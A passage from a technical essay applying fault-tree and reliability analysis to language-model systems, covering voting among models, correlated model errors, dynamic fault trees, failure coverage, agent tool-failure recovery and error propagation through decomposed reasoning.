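| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

The estimates assume that 80% of future substances have several statements. Their ranges come from varying the assumptions made before the test and do not include sampling error.

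The models failed 37 times in all, and the vote masked 36 of these failures. The vote protected well against the weaker models but did not clearly beat the best one, GPT-5-mini, which never failed. It would be most useful to someone who did not know in advance which model was best.

The only failure under voting happened on acetone. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the system required the other two models to agree. GPT-5-mini read one statement correctly, but Qwen omitted it, so the vote dropped it. One omission is harmless when there are three answers and the other two are right, but it is fatal when there are only two answers. The researchers' model of the system had left out this fallback rule, which was part of the voting step.

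Their model gives the system's probability of failure as v + (1 − v)Φ, where v is the probability that the voter fails and Φ is the probability that the vote fails even when the voter works. On substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini never failed, so the vote could fail only if both of the others did. If their failures are independent, Φ = 7/69 × 30/70 = 0.043. A voter that fails 0.1% of the time raises the system's probability of failure to 0.044, and one that fails 5% of the time raises it to 0.091, which is little better than Gemini alone at 0.101.

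This overstates the risk somewhat, because two models can fail without the vote failing. If one omits statement H1 and another omits H2, both statements still get two votes out of three. In this test, however, the vote would have failed in any run where both Gemini and Qwen failed. Gemini returned no statements when it failed and Qwen omitted one, so that statement would have had at most one vote.

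A version of the beta factor accounts for shared causes. A fraction γ of the best model's failure probability comes from a cause that makes all three models fail, and the remaining failures are independent. With a perfect voter, raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the upper estimate of the system's failure probability only from 0.061 to 0.071. The increase is small because the best model rarely fails and γ applies only to its failure probability. This calculation omits causes that affect only Gemini and Qwen, which could raise the system's failure probability more because two models are enough to decide the vote.

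The data provide little evidence about whether such causes exist. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, they should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's came from three others. If one substance for Gemini and three for Qwen were chosen at random from the seven, the probability of no overlap would be 4/7. Reading the same page ten times also provides much less evidence than reading ten different pages. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted by substance instead of by call, the estimates for the vote and GPT-5-mini overlapped.

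The vote also protects only against errors in the last stage. If the first agent found the page for the wrong chemical, three accurate readings of that page would all give the wrong hazards.

### Voting at every step

In a long task, the benefit of voting depends on where the votes take place. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. Voting on complete 1,000-step solutions would not help, since almost all of them would be wrong.

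Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, vote on each step instead. Their system, MAKER, keeps asking a language model for the next step until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer. The probability that the right one wins is

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ].

To see why, take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap right and wrong throughout. The result is an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winner has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the original sequence is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every pair of sequences, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins. If a task has s steps and errors are independent, the probability of getting all of them right is

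[1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The formula gives these probabilities of completing it without an error:

| Required lead k | Model errs on 1% of steps | Model errs on 0.1% of steps |
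|---|---|---|
| 2 | Almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

A small increase in k greatly improves reliability, and the k needed for a given reliability grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, with k = 3, and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and some of them were not. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been one or two such steps at most, but there were many more when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. MAKER therefore discarded both kinds of answer, on the theory that they were signs of confused reasoning. This reduced shared errors but did not eliminate them.

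One step needed 18 votes. In two sample wrong answers, the model treated the bottom disk of a stack as the top one and proposed the same illegal move, but it gave a different resulting position each time. MAKER counts a move and its resulting position together, so votes for these two answers were counted separately. If the positions had matched, the votes would have been combined, and the wrong move would have been harder to outvote.

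The method also needs the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong one at every step. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6, the right answer wins with probability 0.23 when k = 3, and a larger k lowers that probability further. In a task where every step matters, one such step is enough to ruin the result.

In MAKER, the puzzle was already divided into single moves, and the prompt contained a strategy that determined each one. In preliminary experiments on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues also let models propose and vote on ways to split the problem. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication has a definite answer and well-known ways of splitting it, so it is still far from an open-ended question.

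### How often language models make the same mistake

MAKER asks the same model repeatedly. Using models from different companies would still leave many shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

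Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Shared errors also make one model less reliable as a check on another. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the answers, because mistakes the two shared counted as correct.

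The overlap can be larger in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

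Asking each model several times may not expose a shared error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When the models gave the same wrong answer, they tended to repeat it across attempts. The evidence that they did so more often than chance was weak, with only 12 shared wrong answers and no statistically significant result.

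Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If n judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

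independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed too, but similar results on other tasks suggest that ambiguity is not the whole explanation.

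A vote among models cannot choose the right answer if no model gives it, so the rate at which all the models fail together limits the accuracy of any vote. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No vote among them could therefore have scored above 94.8% on those 330 problems. With just 17 such failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only about 2.3%, so those correlations do not show how often every model fails at once.

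Choosing models that make different mistakes helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the probability that two models both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both models accept 20% of false claims and ρ = 0.36, they jointly accept 9.8%. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Halving the models' error rates instead, with ρ still at 0.36, lowers it to 4.2%.

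Pairing a model with a less similar one helps little if the second model is also less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

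They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check misses the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model is then consistent and the two agree.

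## Failures that depend on order, detection and repair

Detecting an error helps only if something can still correct it. A plain fault tree cannot express this because it shows which parts have failed, but not when they failed or whether anyone noticed.

Suppose a main pump, P, has a standby pump and a switch, S, that starts the standby when P fails. If S fails first, the standby can't start, so the water stops when P fails. If P fails first, S starts the standby, and its later failure has no effect. The same two parts have failed in both cases, so the structure function has the same value. An analyst who uses a plain fault tree must either list {S, P} as a cut set, which overstates the risk, or leave it out and miss a way the system can fail.

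### Dynamic fault trees

Dynamic fault trees add three main gates to the ordinary ones:

| Gate | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-AND | The output occurs if all inputs occur in order from left to right | The switch fails, then the main pump fails |
| Spare | Spares take over one after another, and the output occurs when none is left | A standby pump replaces the main pump |
| Functional dependency | A trigger event makes all the dependent components fail | A network failure cuts off three processors |

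Cut sequences replace cut sets when the order of failures matters. Each one lists failures in an order that causes the top event. Ruijters and Stoelinga give three for this kind of system: ⟨S, P⟩, ⟨P, B⟩ and ⟨B, P⟩. They leave out ⟨P, S⟩ because the system survives failures in that order. The plain cut sets {S, P} and {P, B} are still useful for prevention.

If the switch and the main pump fail at constant rates λS and λP, Stamatelatos and colleagues give the probability that the switch fails first as

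λS / (λP + λS).

If a pump fails on average once in 1,000 hours and a switch once in 4,000, the probability that the switch fails first, which is the dangerous order, is 0.2. This figure assumes that both parts run until they fail, so it does not suit a short mission. Over 100 hours, the probability that both fail is 0.0023, and the probability that they fail in the dangerous order is about half that, 0.0012. When both failures are rare, the two orders are about equally likely, even if one part is much more reliable than the other.

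Idle parts often last longer, so a spare gate also gives each spare a dormancy factor, which multiplies its failure rate while it waits. The factor is 1 for a hot spare, which fails at the same rate as a part in use, and 0 for a cold spare, which cannot fail until it starts. With a perfect switch and two pumps that each fail on average once in 1,000 hours of use, the probability of losing both within 100 hours is 0.0091 if the standby is hot and 0.0047 if it is cold.

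Several spare gates can share one spare. Ruijters and Stoelinga redraw part of their example computer this way, with the third memory unit as a shared spare for the other two. A functional dependency gate makes both processors fail when the power supply fails, so the power supply no longer has to appear twice in the tree. The same gate can represent loops, which plain fault trees do not allow. For example, a spacecraft's power system may need cooling while its cooling system needs power.

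### Markov chains

To calculate probabilities, software usually converts a dynamic fault tree into a Markov chain, a model that moves at random between states, with chances that depend only on the current state. If the standby is cold and always starts when the switch works, the pump system needs three working states:

| Current state | If the running pump fails | If the switch fails |
|---|---|---|
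| Main pump running, switch working | The standby takes over | The main pump keeps running, but without a backup |
| Standby running | The water stops | Nothing changes |
| Main pump running, switch broken | The water stops | Already failed |

The system leaves the first state at the rate λP + λS. From either of the other two, it fails at the rate λP. The probability that the water has stopped by time t is therefore

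1 − [(λP + λS)e^(−λP·t) − λP·e^(−(λP + λS)t)] / λS.

For the failure rates above, this gives a failure probability of 0.0058 after 100 hours. A perfect switch would lower it to 0.0047, and without a standby it would be 0.095.

Markov chains grow quickly. Three components have only eight combinations of working and failed parts, but a chain that also records the order of failures needs 16 states. Analysts can limit the growth by solving independent parts of the tree separately and using Markov chains only where order matters. In one computer system described by Stamatelatos and colleagues, a chain for the whole tree needs about 30 states, but a chain for the only part with spares needs six. They also consider three independent parts with 1,000 states each, which are easy to solve separately but would need a billion states in a single chain. Analysts can also use a program to simulate the system,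 generating random failure times and counting how often the system fails.

### Repair and latent failures

Repairable fault trees add repair boxes, which specify what starts a repair, which components it covers and what policy the repairers follow. A policy might limit how many components they can work on at once or give some priority. The analyst also has to decide what a repair restores. For example, fixing a power supply may bring back the processors that depend on it, or each processor may need its own repair.

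In Ruijters and Stoelinga's repairable version of the computer, repairs to shared parts start only when the whole computer fails. A single broken memory unit therefore stays broken until another failure stops the machine. This is a latent failure, meaning that it stays hidden until something else goes wrong. Redundancy makes latent failures more likely because the system keeps working after a part breaks, so nobody has a reason to look for the fault.

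A component is out of action for longer when its failure goes unnoticed. If it fails at rate λ and people notice at once and repair it in an average time τ, it is out of action for a fraction of about λτ of the time. If only a test every T hours can reveal the failure, that fraction is about ½λT, because on average the failure happens halfway between two tests. The switch fails once in 4,000 hours. It would be unavailable 0.25% of the time with an alarm and ten-hour repairs, but about 5% of the time with no alarm and a test every 400 hours, even if the repair took no time.

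The FAA, the US aviation regulator, acknowledges in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) that its earlier rules did not stop it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers of new large aircraft must now limit the likelihood of such pairs if either failure could stay latent for more than one flight. They must also include in the aircraft's airworthiness limitations any maintenance tasks that their safety assessments show are necessary.

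### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that a system recovers from a fault, given that one occurs. *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Dugan and Trivedi, 1989) examines how coverage affects reliability and how it depends on the way the system handles errors.

Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of a computer fault. Most faults are temporary, and the system may recover by retrying an instruction or returning to an earlier checkpoint. If the fault is permanent, the system may identify the broken part and stop using it, in which case the failure is covered. Otherwise the fault is uncovered and usually makes the whole system fail, for example because a broken unit keeps sending wrong data to the others. In the fault tree, a covered failure enters the usual gate for redundant parts. An uncovered failure is a direct input to the OR gate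 at the top, which makes it a single-point failure even if the part has a spare.

Suppose two units run side by side and either is enough. Each fails with probability q, and the system recovers from a first failure with probability c. The system fails if both units fail, or if one fails and the system does not recover:

q² + 2q(1 − q)(1 − c).

If each unit fails with probability q = 0.01 and coverage is perfect (c = 1), the system's failure probability is 0.0001, a hundred times lower than with one unit. If c = 0.9, it is 0.0021, only about five times lower. If c = 0.5, it is 0.01, the same as with one unit. If c is below 0.5, adding the second unit makes the system more likely to fail, because either unit can fail in a way the system cannot handle.

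More units do not solve the problem:

| Number of units | Perfect coverage | Coverage of 0.99 | Coverage of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00030 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00030 | 0.0030 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00040 | 0.0040 |

Wu, in *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, found this effect in an aircraft's flight controls. Test data gave a coverage of 0.992 when four identical units voted, 0.99 with three, 0.89 when two units compared results, and 0.75 when the last one had to monitor itself. When failures are rare, the failure probability of n units over a mission of length T is approximately

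nλT(1 − c),

where c is the coverage of the first failure. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour and a one-hour mission, this gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ for four units and 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ for three. Removing a unit makes the system slightly more reliable. With perfect coverage, the probability of losing all four would be only about 10⁻¹⁶.

Imperfect coverage resembles common-cause failure in that one event can disable several parts. But a common cause usually affects parts of the same kind, while an uncovered failure in a processor can also disable the memory and everything else connected to it.

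### When an AI agent's tools fail

AI agents also face both reported and silent failures. For example, a search tool may return an error message or the population of the wrong town. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called ToolMaze to compare the two. Its 400 tasks require chains of calls to simulated tools, such as finding a share price, converting it into euros and sending the result. The researchers ran each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault, which makes 2,000 test cases.

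Explicit faults returned an error message, while silent faults returned correctly formatted but wrong data, such as a stock of −5 items or the weather in Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing. Temporary faults affected only the first call, so a retry would work. Permanent faults required the agent to find another route or, if there was none, to stop and report the problem. Zhu and colleagues counted any of these correct responses as a recovery, even if the agent later failed the task for another reason.

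The average recovery rates of the nine models, after a prompt that warned them about possible tool failures, were:

| | Explicit fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

These rates are a form of coverage. Suppose a tool has temporary faults on 10% of calls. At the average rates, an agent would fail to recover on 1.9% of calls if the faults were explicit and on 7.2% if they were silent. A retry would fix either kind of fault, but the agent will retry only if it suspects that something is wrong.

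The warning made a large difference to some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from 8% of temporary silent faults without it and 55% with it. The model could evidently detect many of the errors but did not usually check for them unless warned. The silent errors were all meant to be detectable by common sense, so recovery rates may well be lower for errors that are harder to catch, such as a plausible but wrong population figure.

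An alternative route helped most when it was a simple substitute. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded correctly to 26% of permanent explicit faults when there was no alternative and it had to stop, and to 61% when a simple substitute was available. The rate was 35% when the model had to replace a whole sequence of calls, and 34% on longer tasks with several such choices. The alternative tools correspond to the standby pump, and the model corresponds to the switch.

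Larger models were not much better at recovering. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in success on undisturbed tasks but only 5 points in recovery. Six models from different developers are too few to establish a general rule, and newer models may recover more often.

### Checking an answer before the next step uses it

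It also matters when an agent detects an error, because later steps may already have used the wrong answer. *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organising a task. The first used a single prompt, and the second divided the task into a fixed chain of subtasks. The third used the same subtasks but checked each output against a schema, a description of the fields it must contain. Later subtasks could use only outputs that passed, and after a failure the program retried only the subtask that needed correcting.

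The researchers used GPT-4 and ran each version ten times on two tasks. One was to fix three bugs in a small Python program, where the first bug hid the second and the third was unreachable until both were fixed. The other was to find out why a payment service had run out of memory. Only 2 of 140 subtask outputs failed the check naturally, so the researchers simulated a failure by removing a required field. They measured costs in tokens, the small units of text that a model processes:

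| | Single prompt | Fixed chain | Checked subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, normal run | 703 | 2,181 | 2,225 |
| Bugs, recovery | 703 | 933 | 460 |
| Payment service, normal run | 904 | 2,553 | 2,716 |
| Payment service, recovery | 904 | 1,632 | 436 |

In the payment task, the simulated failure was in the third of five subtasks. The fixed chain had to repeat that subtask and the two after it, which cost more than running the single prompt again. The checked version repeated only one subtask.

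In the payment task, the checked version used 1,812 more tokens than the single prompt when nothing went wrong and saved 468 for each failure, so it would need about four failures per run to use fewer tokens overall. It is easier to justify if the task has to be split anyway, because its normal runs use only slightly more tokens than those of the fixed chain.

All three versions solved both tasks in every run, so the study does not show whether the checks make answers more accurate. A schema can detect a missing field or a word where there should be a number. If an agent reports that town Y grew by 12% when the true figure is 9%, the answer passes because its format is right.

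## Writing a decomposition tree as a fault tree

An analyst who knows the split before the work starts can turn a decomposition tree into a fault tree. The top event is a wrong root answer. The basic events are errors in the splitting step, each direct answer to a sub-question, any vote, and the combining step. The gates depend on how the root answer uses the sub-answers.

| What the root answer needs | Gate | Example |
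|---|---|---|
| Every sub-answer | OR | Comparing the growth of two towns |
| Any one sub-answer, if the system would recognise a wrong one | AND | Finding a factor of 8,051 |
| A majority of three answers to the same question | 2-out-of-3 | Voting on the growth of town X |

Suppose three agents look for a factor of 8,051 in different ways. If one proposes 83, the program can confirm it by division, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. The search fails only if all three agents fail, which happens about once in 8,000 attempts if each fails independently 5% of the time. The AND gate is correct only because division would expose a wrong proposal. A program that accepted the first proposal without checking could adopt a wrong one even if the other two agents were right. A growth figure can't be checked this way, because nobody can tell from 12% alone whether it is the true figure for X.

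When a wrong sub-answer passes upwards, the step that uses it has a command fault. If the combining step names town Y because it received 14% for Y instead of 9%, it has still compared the figures correctly. It would be at fault itself only if it had the right figures and named the wrong town. The analyst puts the wrong input and the step's own error under an OR gate.

### The two towns

Suppose X grew by 12% and Y by 9%, so the right answer is X. For now, assume that every error is serious enough to change the result. The fault tree is then:

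```
Root answer names the wrong town               OR
├─ S: splitting step asks the wrong questions
├─ Wrong figure for X                          OR
│  ├─ V: voting step fails
│  └─ At least two answers are wrong           2-out-of-3
│     └─ X1, X2, X3
├─ Y: answer about Y is wrong
└─ C: combining step fails
```

Its structure function is

φ = S ∨ V ∨ Y ∨ C ∨ (X1 ∧ X2) ∨ (X1 ∧ X3) ∨ (X2 ∧ X3).

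A bad split, a failed vote, a wrong answer about Y and a failed combining step are each fatal alone. A wrong answer about X is fatal only if another answer about X is also wrong.

If each of the seven errors has a probability of 5% and they are independent, at least two answers about X are wrong with probability 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ = 0.00725. The root answer is therefore wrong with probability

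1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.99275 = 0.191.

Asking about X once, with no vote, gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185, so the vote does harm. It replaces a single answer that is wrong 5% of the time with a procedure that is wrong 5.7% of the time, almost entirely because of voter errors. The vote helps only if the voter errs less than about 4.3% of the time.

| Arrangement | Root answer wrong |
|---|---|
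| Three answers about X, voter errs 5% of the time | 19.1% |
| One answer about X, no vote | 18.5% |
| Three answers about X, voter errs 0.1% of the time | 15.0% |
| Three answers about each town, both voters err 0.1% of the time | 11.2% |

In the original arrangement, making the answer about Y perfect would remove 22% of the root's failure probability, while making one of the three answers about X perfect would remove only 2%. The extra answers went to X, although Y had no backup. Voting on the answers about both towns still would not prevent errors in the splitting and combining steps, which together make the root wrong 9.75% of the time.

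Real votes may help less than these figures suggest, because copies of a model often make the same mistakes.

### A bad split affects every copy

Suppose the splitting step produces questions about how many people each town gained, instead of its percentage growth. X grew from 50,000 to 56,000 people and Y from 100,000 to 109,000. All three answers about X are 6,000, so the vote is unanimous. The answer about Y is 9,000, and the combining step picks the larger number. The root answer is therefore Y, which is wrong, even though every step after the split was correct.

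As in the chemical database system of Tunctürk and colleagues, a vote cannot mask an error that every copy inherits from an earlier step. The fault tree shows this if the analyst enters S separately under each copy. Each copy then gives a useless figure if it errs itself or if the split is bad, and the 2-out-of-3 gate simplifies to

S ∨ (X1 ∧ X2) ∨ (X1 ∧ X3) ∨ (X2 ∧ X3).

S is a repeated event, like the computer's power supply, and is enough by itself to make the figure for X useless. With a perfect voter, the figure is useless 5.7% of the time. An analyst who mistook the three entries for S for separate splitting errors would calculate only 2.7%.

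A vote can protect against a bad split if it takes place after the whole procedure. Suppose the model runs the procedure three times, each time with a new split and one answer per town, and then votes on the three root answers. Each run is wrong 18.5% of the time. If the voter errs 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong 9.1% of the time, which is less often than if the model votes on each town separately. The vote also protects against errors in the combining step. It works only if the runs do not all misread the question in the same way, and this is a real danger when one model makes all three splits.

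### Errors too small to matter

The tree treats each figure as either right or wrong, but the size of an error also matters. If the model reports 10% for Y instead of 9%, X still comes out ahead, so the error is harmless. If it reports 14%, the error is fatal. Engineers have similar trouble with partial failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that a valve that opens only partway is hard to model because it can stop at any point.

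One form of INHIBIT gate can represent a cause that is necessary for an event but does not always produce it. The gate's condition gives the proportion of cases in which the cause produces the event. If only half of the errors about Y are large enough to change the comparison, Y's fatal error rate is 2.5%, and the root is wrong 17.0% of the time instead of 19.1%.

This proportion depends on the question as well as the model. When the towns grew by 12% and 9%, overstating Y's growth by two percentage points doesn't change which town grew faster. If Y had grown by 11%, the same error would reverse the result and so be fatal. An agent with a constant error rate can therefore be important in one comparison and almost irrelevant in another, and nobody knows the true gap in advance. The reported gap gives some guidance afterwards, because if it is large, only a large error could have reversed the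 result.

In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) tested the simple OR gate on a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The system has a planner, an evaluator that judges the evidence, and a generator that writes the answer. The researchers estimated each stage's uncertainty from how much its output varied across repeated runs or, for the generator, from the model's confidence in its answer. They then assumed that the whole system would fail if any stage failed. They tested two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Nano, on 200 questions each from the StrategyQA and HotpotQA collections.

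On StrategyQA, the gate greatly overestimated the probability of failure. The expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed rates) was 0.48 for one model and 0.49 for the other, compared with 0.14 and 0.11 on HotpotQA. The lower error on HotpotQA is weak evidence that the OR gate suits it, because the models were wrong more often there, so pessimistic predictions were bound to fit better. The gate was not the only source of error on StrategyQA, where the planner's and evaluator's uncertainty estimates were worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

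Donaldson and colleagues propose replacing the gate with a "noisy OR", in which each stage's failure brings down the system only with a certain probability. If step i errs with probability eᵢ and a proportion fᵢ of its errors are fatal, and the steps are independent, the root answer is right with probability

(1 − e₁f₁)(1 − e₂f₂)(1 − e₃f₃)…

This allows for inconsequential errors, but it still assumes that a further error can never help.

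### Errors that cancel out

A further error can sometimes correct the root answer, so the system is not coherent. Suppose the model reports 14% for Y instead of 9%, which by itself would make the root answer wrong. If the vote also gives 17% for X instead of 12%, the root answer is correctly X again.

In that case, if somebody corrects the figure for X but not the one for Y, a right root answer becomes wrong.

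The combining step can cancel errors too. Suppose that whenever it fails, it names the town with the lower figure. The root answer is then wrong if either the earlier steps have reversed the order of the towns or the combining step fails, but not both, which makes the gate an exclusive OR. If each error has a 5% chance of occurring, the root is wrong 18.4% of the time, compared with 19.1% under the ordinary OR gate. The difference is small because double errors are rare at this rate.

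Language models can err much more often than valves. If every error in the example had a probability of 30%, the ordinary OR gate would give a failure probability of 81%, while the exclusive OR would give 59%. Making the combining step perfect would raise the exclusive-OR figure to 73%, because the step would no longer reverse wrong comparisons by accident. Jahanian warns that reliability need not change in one direction in non-coherent systems, and advises analysts to check how their software handles such trees. An analyst who wants to keep the tree coherent can ignore the chance that errors cancel and treat the result as a pessimistic estimate.

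A reused sub-answer can produce matching errors. Suppose the model first works out which years "the past decade" covers and then uses those years for every growth figure. A mistake about the years is a repeated event, because it appears under all three answers about X and under the answer about Y. In the tree, it is therefore fatal on its own. But the root answer is still right if X also grew faster in the wrong decade. Using the wrong years for only one town could be worse, because the model would be comparing different periods.

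### Types of failure

Engineers can replace the single category "wrong" with several types of failure. Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues, in *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*, describe a method that does this and builds the fault trees automatically. Its full name is Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies. It normally uses three types:

| Type | Meaning | Example from the two towns |
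|---|---|---|
| Omission | An output is missing | The agent returns no figure for Y |
| Commission, or false output | An output appears when there should be none | The agent invents a figure although no population records exist |
| Malfunction, such as a wrong value | An output appears but is wrong or comes at the wrong time | The agent returns 14% instead of 9% |

The analyst writes a short formula for each component, giving the causes of each type of failure at its output. For example, a component's output may be missing because its input is missing or because the component has broken down. Software then starts from a failure of the whole system and works backwards, matching each component's input failures with the output failures of the components that feed it. If it reaches the same branch twice, it can share the branch instead of copying it, so that the tree still treats a repeated event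 as a single event. Because each formula concerns only one component, analysts can store it in a library and reuse it in other systems.

A component can also change one type of failure into another. For example, a component that shuts down when it receives a wrong value turns that error into an omission. In the towns question, the combining step could refuse to answer when a figure is missing. Suppose that Y's 5% error rate consists of 2% missing figures and 3% wrong ones. The root answer would then name the wrong town 17.1% of the time and be missing 2% of the time. Refusing would not make the model right more often, but a missing answer is easier to notice than a wrong one. An analyst should give the two outcomes separate top events.

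HiP-HOPS also lets users define their own failure types, such as "too high" and "too low". If X has in fact grown faster than Y, the dangerous errors are a figure for X that is too low and a figure for Y that is too high, and the reverse is true if Y has grown faster. An analyst who does not know which grew faster can draw a tree for each case. These types record the direction of an error but not its size, so the analyst cannot use them to tell whether two errors cancel.

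Tunctürk and colleagues used this kind of failure logic for their chemical database system, but wrote the formulas by hand. They note that HiP-HOPS normally takes its probabilities from component data sheets, which do not exist for language models, so they used ranges estimated from tests. They plan to use a related tool, HiP-HOPS-LLM, which can derive the failure logic from the code of an agent workflow.

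### A step's own errors and inherited ones

To trace errors through a chain of reasoning, an analyst has to know which earlier steps each step relies on. The order of a model's written steps does not show this, because step 7 may depend on steps 2 and 4 but not on 6.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to add the missing links between steps. For each step, the model identifies the premises, which are the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to check it. The links turn the chain into a directed acyclic graph, like a fault tree with shared branches. A model then checks each step's calculation in isolation and its logic against only its premises. Finally, a program follows the links to find steps that are sound in themselves but depend on a wrong premise.

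Mukherjee and colleagues call a step's own mistake a native error and an inherited one an accumulation error. Suppose a model writes that Y had 90,000 people at the start of the decade, when the correct figure is 100,000, and then divides a gain of 9,000 by 90,000 to get 10%. The first step contains a native error. The division is correct but uses the wrong population, so it has an accumulation error, which engineers would call a command fault.

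The researchers tested the method on solutions to mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had written. For incorrect solutions to school-level problems, they measured how often two larger models classified each kind of step correctly:

| Kind of step | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, premises only | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
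| Correct | 96% | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Native error | 48% | 55% | 61% | 75% |
| Accumulation error | 13% | 45% | 12% | 58% |

The links helped most with inherited errors, although GPT-4o still misclassified more than half of them. The links also made the models more likely to reject correct steps. Errors the researchers inserted were easier to find than natural ones, so tests with artificial errors can make a checker look better than it is.

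The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. When two authors checked 71 samples by hand, they disagreed with 4 of its premise labels and 5 of its error labels. The tested models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

An accumulation error is not necessarily fatal, because the final answer may not depend on the step where it occurs, or the error may be too small to matter. If no path of links leads from a step to the final answer, an error in that step cannot spread to the answer.

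They can also make an error look more serious than it is. A set of premises resembles a minimal path set, because it is enough to support the step and contains nothing unnecessary. If two separate arguments support the same conclusion, there are two such sets, and when one argument contains an error, the other still supports the conclusion. Mukherjee and colleagues record only one set of premises per step, so their graph would not show this redundancy.

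### Bugs that the diagram does not show

Even a complete diagram of a fixed workflow leaves out much of what can go wrong. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 861 problem reports from 13 open-source frameworks for building AI agent workflows. Excluding problems with configuration, the software environment or the quality of the model's answers left 783 bugs in the workflows themselves. Only about a quarter of these were visible in the graph of steps and connections, and the rest depended on how individual steps behaved.

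In one research workflow, the checking step always sent the work back to the analysis step, so the loop had no exit. One run cost $47,000 when it should have cost less than $50. The bug was visible in the workflow's graph, although each step looked fine by itself.

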